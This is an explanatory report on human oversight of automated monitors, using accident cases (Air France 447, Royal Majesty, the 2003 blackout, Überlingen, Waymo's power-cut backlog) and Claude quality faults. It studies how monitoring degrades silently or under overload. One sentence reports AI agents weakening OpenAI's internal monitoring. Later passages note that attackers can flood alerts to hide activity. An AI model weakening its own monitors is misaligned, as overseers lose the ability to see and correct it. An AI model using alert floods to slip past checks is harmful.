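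At 120 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds has travelled about 90 metres, but may not have an accurate idea of where the other cars are until 7 to 12 seconds have passed, or 230 to 400 metres. The United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. Judging by the laboratory clips, ten seconds is about enough to locate the other cars but not to judge all their speeds. The comparison is rough, because people in the laboratory only had to study the scene, and a driver needs to know about the nearest few cars more than the whole road.

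*The Out-of-the-Loop Concept* (Merat and colleagues, 2019) defines a driver as in the loop only when both controlling the car and monitoring the road. Someone who holds the wheel without monitoring the road is still out of the loop. Merat and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers lacked concrete evidence for the common claim that more automation leaves drivers less able to intervene.

A hospital analyst who clicks to acknowledge an alarm is like a driver with hands on the wheel. A manager could record that the analyst responded within four seconds without learning whether the analyst knew what was happening on the network.

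### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

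The disconnection also switched the flight controls to a mode with fewer protections. In the normal mode, computers stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. After the switch, the pilots had a stall warning, but the computers would no longer prevent a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

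| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, and the pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
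| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew took the controls very quickly but could not work out what was happening to the aircraft. They noticed the failure immediately, and within 11 seconds one of them had correctly said that the speed readings were missing. The BEA found that they never connected the missing speeds with the procedure for that situation, did not recognise that the aircraft was approaching a stall and never diagnosed the stall once they were in it.

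Meanwhile, in the first seconds, the pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb and lose speed. The other co-pilot read out the messages on the monitoring screen in no clear order, noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing to about 38,000 feet. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but acting before understanding the problem had given the crew a second, more dangerous one.

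The stall warning then misled them. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was by then deep in a stall and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot flying later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The captain, who had missed the beginning, returned almost exactly when the warning stopped.

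Los Angeles Times' *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots poor training* (2012) quotes the investigators as saying that, in the first minute, failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of cooperation led to "total loss of cognitive control". The article also reports that they doubted training had built and maintained the skills the crew needed. However, all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the previous training season, so they knew such a failure could happen.

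The instruments contradicted one another, it was dark and turbulent, and the two co-pilots did not coordinate well, so the crash cannot be blamed only on the hours of watching an autopilot. The BEA also studied other cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Those crews had been relying on autopilots too, and they kept their aircraft under control. The accident does show that people can receive an immediate, accurate alert and still be unable to act on it. The crew knew that the autopilot was off, but they had to work out why it had disconnected, which instruments they could still trust and what the aircraft was doing, all while flying it.

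## Can the AI's monitoring get worse without anyone noticing?

When an assistant degrades silently, the operator doesn't know there is anything to take over. The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, knew within seconds that their autopilot had disconnected. In the cases below, ships' officers, control-room staff and doctors worked with monitoring that had failed without their knowledge, for periods of an hour and a half to more than three years.

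### What silence proves

As before, a threat arises at the hospital in 1 hour out of 100, and the assistant catches 95% of threats when it is working normally and 20% when it is degraded. For simplicity, this example assumes that it never raises a false alarm, so an hour is silent either because no threat arose or because the assistant missed one.

The calculations on checking showed that a threat then goes unflagged in 1 hour out of 2,000 with a fully working assistant and 1 out of 125 with a degraded one. Excluding the hours with an alert barely changes these figures, so the chance that an hour without an alert contains a threat is about 0.05% with a fully working assistant and 0.80% with a degraded one.

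Without an assistant, the chance would be 1%. Silence from the fully working assistant therefore cuts the risk by about 95%, while silence from the degraded one cuts it by only 20%, even though the analyst's screen looks the same in both cases.

The analyst usually doesn't know whether the assistant is degraded. Suppose it is degraded 5% of the time without anyone noticing. Out of 200,000 hours, it works normally for 190,000, during which 1,900 threats arise and it misses 95. During the other 10,000 hours, 100 threats arise and it misses 80.

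| Assistant over 200,000 hours | Threats missed | Silent hours | Chance that a silent hour hides a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole throughout | 100 | 198,100 | 0.05% |
| Degraded throughout | 1,600 | 199,600 | 0.80% |
| Degraded 5% of the time | 175 | 198,175 | 0.09% |

A risk of 0.09% still sounds small, and it is not unreasonable for an analyst to relax on an average night. But 80 of the 175 missed threats, or 46%, fall in the 5% of hours when the assistant is degraded. Ending the silent degradation would prevent 75 of the 175 misses. Raising the assistant's detection rate from 95% to 100% would prevent 95, but is probably much harder.

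In principle, a long silence should arouse suspicion, because a degraded assistant raises fewer alerts. On these figures it raises one every 500 hours on average, compared with one every 105 hours when it is working properly. But the evidence builds up slowly. The probability of a silent hour is 99.80% if the assistant is degraded and 99.05% if it is working properly, so each silent hour multiplies the odds of degradation by only about 1.0076. If the analyst starts with a 5% suspicion that the assistant has been degraded all along, 100 silent hours raise it to 10%. The suspicion passes one in fifteen, the level at which hourly checks became worthwhile, after about 40 silent hours, or five shifts. Most people would worry less after that long without an alert.

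Real assistants raise false alarms, which makes it easier to notice when alerts stop completely. An analyst who is used to 20 alerts a shift will wonder about a shift with none. A partial loss is harder to notice, because a drop to 17 alerts could just as well be chance.

### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

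The autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current, which were pushing the ship westwards by about half a mile an hour. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned route, so the map on the main display showed the ship on course while it was drifting off the route.

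The equipment did produce some warnings. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high in the chart room, behind the main console. It could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The receiver marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had expected a failed receiver to send blank data and had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to a shipping association, describes the result as a "silent" failure.

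The autopilot had an alarm meant to detect bad position data. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning, compared this with the receiver's position, and sounded the alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed measurements, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

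| Time | What happened | How the officers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 13:00 | The receiver loses its satellite signal and shows "DR" | Nobody notices |
| 10 June, 18:45 | A buoy appears on the radar where the chief officer expects the one marking the Boston shipping lanes | The chief officer accepts it without seeing it, although it is probably another buoy some 15 miles away |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lanes do not normally see | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing |
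| About 21:45 | The next buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the captain that it has |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | |

The officers had several ways to discover the error. A second receiver, which used an older land-based radio system, showed the correct position at the place where the ship grounded. A longer radar range would have shown Nantucket. The depth sounder had an alarm, but it was still set to zero metres, the harbour setting. At the usual three metres, it would have gone off perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding.

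They did not use this evidence because the map already seemed to show where they were. The second officer explained his false report about the buoy by saying that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. Because he trusted the map, he doubted the radar instead of treating the missing buoy as a warning.

The captain did require the officers to check the ship's position by plotting it on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map. To copy them, the officers must have read the receiver's small screen about 30 times after the failure. They all knew what the letters on it meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The chief officer said he had compared the two receivers that afternoon and found their positions only about a mile apart, but the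 National Transportation Safety Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

Earlier faults may have misled the crew about what a failure would look like. When something blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, the map used to jump and the position alarm usually sounded. The officers called this "chopping" and learned to recognise bad GPS data by it. A few months before the accident, the company moved the antenna to reduce the problem. On this voyage the map did not jump, and the officers probably took that as a sign that the data were good.

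The Board listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the causes, followed by poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming operators is weaker here than in the case of the hospital's analyst, because the officers could have checked the second receiver in seconds and the ship was approaching one of the most dangerous stretches of the American coast. Still, the navigation system had generally been reliable since the ship entered service three years earlier, and the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident. The main console also did not show that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning.

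### The FirstEnergy control room

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had to look for evidence that their display was wrong, whereas the control room at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, repeatedly received such evidence by phone.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how it began. At 14:14 the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing one of them, and new data piled up behind it. The company had not set up anything to alert operators if this program failed. The rest of the system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations, so for the next hour and a half outsiders often knew more about FirstEnergy's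 grid than its own operators did.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarms stop |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, telephones about a shared line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main computer running the alarms fails, then its backup, and each failure automatically pages the computer staff |
| 15:05 | A major line touches an overgrown tree and disconnects |
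| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main computer and believe that they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP telephones again, with confirmation from the site, and the operator replies that there has been no alarm |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines disconnect after touching trees |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that "we've got something seriously sick" |
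| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects and the blackout starts to spread |

AEP's calls could have meant that AEP was mistaken or that FirstEnergy's alarms were broken. FirstEnergy's operators seem to have considered only the first possibility. They took the lack of an alarm as evidence that the line was fine, when the calls should have made them doubt the alarms. The lack of an alarm even influenced AEP, which decided after the second call to treat its own recordings of the fault as a "fluke".

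By 14:25 FirstEnergy's operators had heard that three remote terminals had failed. From 14:54, charts in the control room showed flat lines because they were receiving no new data, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. At times the screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the normal one to three. At 15:35 several callers, including the operator of a nuclear power station, reported disturbances within minutes of each other. One FirstEnergy operator concluded that the trouble must be somebody else's, because "I'm not showing anything".

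Each of these clues had an innocent explanation, and nobody put them together. The operators worked in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely told each other what callers had said. Unlike many control rooms, theirs had no wall map of the grid, which might have shown disconnected lines.

The company's computer staff had known about the computer failure since they were first paged, but they did not tell the operators, who depended on the alarms. After the restart, they did not ask whether the alarms were working. One internal telephone call could have revealed the problem to the operators, without any new technology.

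A regional organisation called MISO was also supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid, but its software for predicting overloads had stopped giving usable results at 12:15. An analyst corrected the fault, forgot to set the software to run automatically again, and went to lunch. Further problems followed, and the software was not fully back in service until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread. This second layer of monitoring had failed for reasons unrelated to the stalled alarms.

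If the operators had known about the alarm failure earlier, they might have prevented the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, would have stopped it if done before the fourth line disconnected. But the operators learned of the failure 24 minutes before that line disconnected and did not cut any demand. They had never practised for such an emergency. An extra hour and a half would have given them time to scan the measurements by hand and ask for help, but it is less certain that they would have taken a step as drastic as cutting demand.

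### Hospital alerts that stopped

The grounding and the blackout revealed the failures that led to them, but a failure can last much longer when the harm is slow and spread over many people. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the software that reminds doctors about tests and treatments at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

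One reminder suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid gland, for a year without a recent test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders still appeared. New patients would not have been due for a reminder for a year, so at first the change had no effect. After that the number of reminders slowly fell.

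The fault came to light in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed, when the reminder failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating the software. In that time the reminder had appeared 23,519 times, about 71% of the 33,293 times the researchers would have expected. Anyone checking whether it worked could have found plenty of recent cases in which it had appeared. A heartbeat signal would not have revealed the fault either, because the software was still running.

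The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active reminders had appeared over the years. One, which prompted doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. Someone had, apparently by accident, added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about whether the child smoked. Neither condition specified which answer to accept, so no child met them. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four continued normally.

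Wright and colleagues estimate that the lead fault suppressed 176,708 reminders over 850 days. Far fewer children were affected, since the same reminder can appear several times in one visit. The study did not establish how many children missed a test, because doctors can order one without a reminder. It does show that a hospital with unusually advanced tools for managing its reminders lost a safety check for more than two years without recording it. Someone eventually removed the two conditions, also without recording the change.

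The hospital's other two faults produced too many reminders, and users complained almost immediately. After one software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy displayed suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear. A doctor can see that such a reminder is absurd, but each doctor would have had to remember the rule to notice that a reminder was missing. The missing reminders were obvious only on a graph covering all the patients, and nobody had been drawing one.

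The same researchers surveyed 29 doctors in charge of information systems, mostly at other hospitals, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so the proportion may not be typical. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, and only six from reviewing how the system was performing. Users mostly report wrong alerts and seldom report missing ones, so surveys like this one probably undercount silent failures.

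Later work suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine more cases, which again included alerts that failed to appear.

### Six faults in Claude

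The hospital's reminders were simple rules, and a programmer who read the faulty ones could see why they never fired. It is harder to tell whether a large language model is working properly, because its answers vary even when nothing is wrong. Two accounts from Anthropic describe periods when its Claude models gave worse answers than they should have.

These were general assistants that people used for programming, writing and conversation, not safety monitors. Neither account measures how well Claude would have detected threats during those weeks. Both are relevant because companies also build monitoring products on general models, and the accounts show how long a leading developer can take to find out that its own product has got worse.

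| Fault | Dates | Share affected, where Anthropic gave one |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | From 5 August 2025, with a fix on 4 September that took until 18 September to reach every platform | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray foreign characters and coding errors in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | None given |
| Errors in choosing the next word | Late August to 12 September 2025 | None given |
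| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | None given |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | None given |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | None given |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first period. About 30% of people who used Claude Code while requests were being misrouted had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests misrouted was far smaller, since each person sends many. Some users fared much worse than others because after one request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Other users saw nothing wrong, so the complaints contradicted one another.

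Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because errors in a small share of requests barely change an average score. If 0.8% of requests go astray, the average can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every one of those requests fails completely. Ordinary variation between test runs can easily hide a change of that size. Most of the affected requests probably did not fail completely, since Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how it spread requests across its servers.

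The faults of 2026 lay in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company reduced the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program seem frozen. The company announced the change in the program itself, so the degradation was not silent. Most users still kept the new setting, although some complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, so telling people about a reduction evidently does not guarantee that they will respond to it.

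A bug silently cleared Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the program went on clearing it at every later step. Claude therefore continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automatic test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce, and they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

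Some users normally worked in these resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he had 11 of them open at the time and estimates that he did more of his prompting in them than in new sessions. A test that reflects the average user can therefore miss a fault that affects a particular user all day.

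Anthropic tested the instruction to keep answers short internally for several weeks and found no sign of harm. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. A hospital that buys a monitoring product would be unlikely to do better at catching such a drop, because it has fewer tests than the developer and may not be told that anything has changed.

Users did notice, and Anthropic says their reports led it to the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had become more likely to change code without studying it first. Laurenzo could measure this because Claude Code records everything it reads and edits.

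Monitoring systems can also lose coverage because of the AI they monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October 2026.

People who use Claude interactively read its answers, so they have a chance to notice if the quality falls. InfoQ quoted a user who pointed out that in automated work the same drop is "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The hospital's analyst has even less chance of noticing. If the assistant starts to overlook one threat in three, its remaining alerts may be as accurate and well explained as ever, and the analyst never sees the threats it missed.

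## What happens when the AI is working but overloaded?

Even when nothing at the hospital has broken, the network can produce events faster than the assistant can read them. The assistant's findings then arrive late or cover only some of the events.

### How the delay grows

Suppose the assistant can read 100 events a minute on average, events arrive at random, and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of minutes between an event's arrival and the assistant finishing with it is one divided by the spare capacity in events per minute. When 80 events arrive each minute, the spare capacity is 20, so the average delay is a twentieth of a minute, or 3 seconds.

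| Events arriving per minute | Spare capacity | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 3 seconds |
| 95 | 5 | 12 seconds |
| 99 | 1 | 60 seconds |
| 120 | None | Two minutes after ten minutes, and still growing |

Going from 80 events a minute to 99 adds less than a quarter to the load but makes the delay 20 times as long. Random arrivals come in clusters, and an assistant with little spare capacity is still working through one cluster when the next arrives. At 120 a minute, 20 events join the backlog every minute, so after ten minutes 200 are waiting and a new arrival waits two minutes. If the rate then drops back to 80, the assistant needs another ten minutes to catch up, so a ten-minute surge leaves the analyst with old information for twenty minutes. The delay is longest at the end of the surge, when the analyst may be deciding whether to disconnect the backups.

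Alerts on real networks can come in larger bursts than this model assumes. In *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, Gurjar and Camp (2026) studied 251 million alerts that an intrusion detection program raised at a large American university over one winter. The average was 4,309 alerts a minute, but the busiest minute had 104,720. An assistant sized to run at 80% of capacity on average could read about 5,400 a minute. The busiest minute alone would put it more than 18 minutes behind, and it would need about an hour and a half of average traffic to catch up. The paper's totals do not quite agree with one another, but the discrepancy is small compared with a peak 24 times the average.

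Reading only the critical alerts would not have solved the problem. They averaged fewer than six a minute but peaked at 1,225 in one minute, which would take an analyst about 20 hours to read at a minute each.

Gurjar and Camp also trained a model to predict whether the volume would reach its top 5% within the next half hour. For critical alerts, it caught 93% of cases, and 94% of its warnings were right. A centre could use such warnings to call in help before a surge. But these figures probably overstate how well the model predicts new surges, because they also include correct predictions, made during a surge, that it would continue. Those are much easier to make than predictions of when a surge will start.

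### What an overloaded assistant can do

Queueing is only one way to deal with too many events, and each way leaves the analyst with a different picture of the network.

| What the assistant does | What the analyst still gets | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|
| Queues the events | Everything, eventually | An up-to-date picture |
| Reads a random sample | The general pattern of the night | Single events that matter |
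| Ranks events and reads the top ones | Prompt alerts about whatever looks serious | Threats that look ordinary |
| Switches to a faster, weaker check | Prompt alerts about obvious threats | Subtle threats |
| Drops events when its memory is full | Alerts about the events it had room for | Part of the busiest period |

At 120 events a minute, an assistant that samples events reads five out of every six. If each threat leaves a single trace, the assistant catches 79% of threats instead of 95%, so it misses about four times as many. Sampling does much less harm when an intruder leaves dozens of traces, since some of them will probably be in the sample.

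If the assistant ranks events to choose which to read, it has to do so before it has read them properly, using whatever clues are quick to check. An intruder's login with a nurse's stolen password looks much like the nurse's own. While the surge lasts, the 20 lowest-ranked events each minute go unread, and the intruder's login could be among them.

An overloaded assistant that switches to a weaker check becomes a degraded one, and a check that times out may let the activity through. Unless the console shows the backlog or the change of method, the analyst will take a lack of alerts to mean that the assistant has examined everything.

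Passing the excess to the analyst doesn't help much, because overloaded people take similar shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes analysts who write rules to suppress whole classes of alert, skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. These habits leave blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. If the assistant's ranking also uses those scores, the analyst and the assistant will tend to overlook the same events.

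### Why overload and danger arrive together

A single incident can produce thousands of events. If an intruder starts encrypting the hospital's files, the assistant has to read all the resulting file changes, failed logins and error messages. So many events make it easy to see that something is wrong, but harder to find the login that started the attack or to notice a second intrusion elsewhere.

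An adversary can also make noise in one place to draw attention from another. Gurjar and Camp raise the possibility that attackers deliberately cause surges, but they did not measure how often this happens.

Average performance figures can hide how much worse an AI assistant does when it is overloaded. Suppose the assistant catches 95% of threats when it keeps up and 60% when it is overloaded, and it is overloaded 1% of the time. If threats arrived regardless of the load, it would catch 94.65% of them overall, and the overload would cause little concern. If half of all threats arrived during that 1% of the time, it would catch only 77.5%. A supplier who tests the product on ordinary traffic would report a figure close to 94.65%.

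The operator may be busiest just when the AI is overloaded. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who handles the combat systems and also watches for intrusions on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The technician has the least attention to spare when the boat is shallow, manoeuvring and surrounded by other vessels. According to the paper, an intrusion would also do the most damage then, and the crew might be unable to ask experts on shore for help.

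Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's workload from readings the boat already takes, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. When the workload is high, the assistant would hold back low-value alerts and show only the riskiest step of a serious one. When the boat's outside connections are active, it would let more alerts through, since an attack is more likely. Nobody has yet tested this design on a crew. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that it could teach technicians to approve whatever the assistant decides, so they would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the technician review some of them.

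Such a design also needs a measure of workload that an attacker can't manipulate. If the assistant treated a flood of alerts as a sign that the technician was busy, an attacker could trigger one to make the assistant hide more. One part of the proposal warns that attackers may influence the volume of alerts, but another part includes that volume in the workload estimate.

### The Überlingen collision

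A person can become overloaded with very little to watch. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. Just before the collision, the Swiss controller responsible for both aircraft was handling only one other, a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation authority (BFU).

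The controller was alone because the second controller had gone to rest, a night-time custom that management had tolerated for years. The Airbus used a different radio frequency, so he had to roll his chair between two workstations, whose screens showed the airspace at different scales. He also had to telephone Friedrichshafen about the landing. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system with his consent, and the backup system, which he tried seven times, was faulty.

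The technicians were reorganising the control centre's computers that night and had put the radar into a reduced mode. It still showed the aircraft, but not the visual warning that normally appears two minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. A separate audible warning still worked, but it sounds only once the aircraft are already too close.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
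|---|---|
| 22 minutes | Technicians switch the radar to the reduced mode |
| About 20 minutes | The second controller leaves to rest |
| About 2 minutes 30 seconds | The visual warning would have appeared |
| 2 minutes 8 seconds | Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, get their own warning and start trying to telephone Zurich |
| 1 minute 43 seconds | The last moment for a normal instruction that would keep the aircraft properly apart |
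| 43 seconds | The controller notices the danger and starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | Collision-avoidance devices on board tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 seconds | The audible warning sounds once in the control room, and nobody hears it |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report their descent while the Airbus is also calling, and the controller does not hear them |

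The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and began to descend. About two seconds later the Boeing's crew, following their device, also began to descend. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

The controller knew that the radar was in a reduced mode and that he had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five, but he did not know that the visual warning was gone. A memorandum mentioned the reduced mode without explicitly saying that the warning would be unavailable, and he had not read the written instructions. The staff who briefed him in person did not explain this either, and most of the Zurich controllers whom the investigators interviewed did not fully know which functions were unavailable in that mode. An operator can therefore receive an accurate notice that a system is degraded and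 still not know that an important function is missing.

A system manager and a technical expert assigned to liaise with the controllers were in the control room and could have helped. Nobody had told the controller why they were there, and he took the expert for another technician. Nobody told him when the main telephone system came back, 55 seconds before the collision. He didn't answer the calls that then came from Karlsruhe, and the BFU thought this was very probably because he believed the system was still out of service.

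The BFU concluded that the visual warning would have given the controller ample time to separate the aircraft. The causes it listed were the late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision to follow that instruction instead of their own device's, the contradictory international rules about such devices, and the staffing. It did not list the missing warning. It is less certain that telling the controller the warning was missing would have saved the aircraft. He might have worked more cautiously or asked his colleague to stay, but he believed he could cope, and when the colleague left, neither of them knew that the Airbus was coming.

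### The San Francisco power cut

More staff would have helped at Zurich, but a larger team can also be overloaded if everyone needs help at once. Waymo's driverless taxis can request help from remote staff when it is unclear what to do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The company introduced these confirmations when it was first putting its cars into service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. Cars stay where they are while waiting for an answer, so the delays caused them to obstruct the street.

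KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or about one for every 43. That can be enough when cars run into trouble at different times and for different reasons, but in a power cut hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, who called the problem an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

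In a fuller account to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The company says its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests surged, and that it suspended the service at about 5:55.

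The city's records fit that timetable only partly. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters reached the burning substation that caused the power cut at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car blocking the way. One blocked road doesn't show that the remote staff were already overloaded. But emergency dispatchers began calling the company's hotline around 3 p.m., and most reports of obstructions came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The company knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city recorded at least four such incidents.

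The 96% figure also does not show how long the cars stood still. A car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away would count as having resolved its own stop. SFMTA asked the regulator to make the durations public, but acknowledged that its own records could not separate the cars' effect from the power cut's.

The people meant to deal with stuck cars were overloaded too. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Most of the emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars. One ambulance arrived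 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way.

The city had several layers of backup: remote staff for the cars, a hotline for when the remote staff failed, and emergency workers who could move a car by hand. The power cut increased demand on all of them at once, so the number of layers was a poor guide to how much help was available.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that the cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This makes sense when most requests have the same cause, because one decision about the blackout can replace thousands about individual junctions. However, people then check fewer junctions, and if someone marks the wrong area, the mistake affects every car there.

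## Do people lose the ability to work without the AI?

Suppose the assistant's supplier tells the hospital that it will switch the assistant off for a month. The analyst has time to study the network's recent history beforehand, so the momentary loss of awareness that makes a sudden takeover hard matters less. The analyst may still do the job less well than before the hospital bought the assistant. People often call this "dependence", a word that covers three different effects.

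One effect is deskilling, in which the analyst examines a login made with a stolen password but no longer sees what is odd about it. Another is reduced effort. The analyst could still spot the login but gives up after a few dull minutes, having got used to an assistant that took seconds. The third comes from plans that assumed the AI would be available. If the hospital has cut the night shift from three analysts to one, even a skilled and hard-working analyst will leave most of the alerts unread.

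| Effect | What would reveal it | How soon it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting loss of skill | People who are trying hard still do worse weeks after the AI has gone | After months or years of use |
| Reduced effort | People give up sooner, but recover when they have a reason to try | Within minutes |
| Plans that assumed help | People who expected help do worse than equally skilled people who did not | As soon as the help fails to arrive |

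Most experiments test people only once, immediately after the AI goes, so they can say little about lasting loss.

### Fractions without warning

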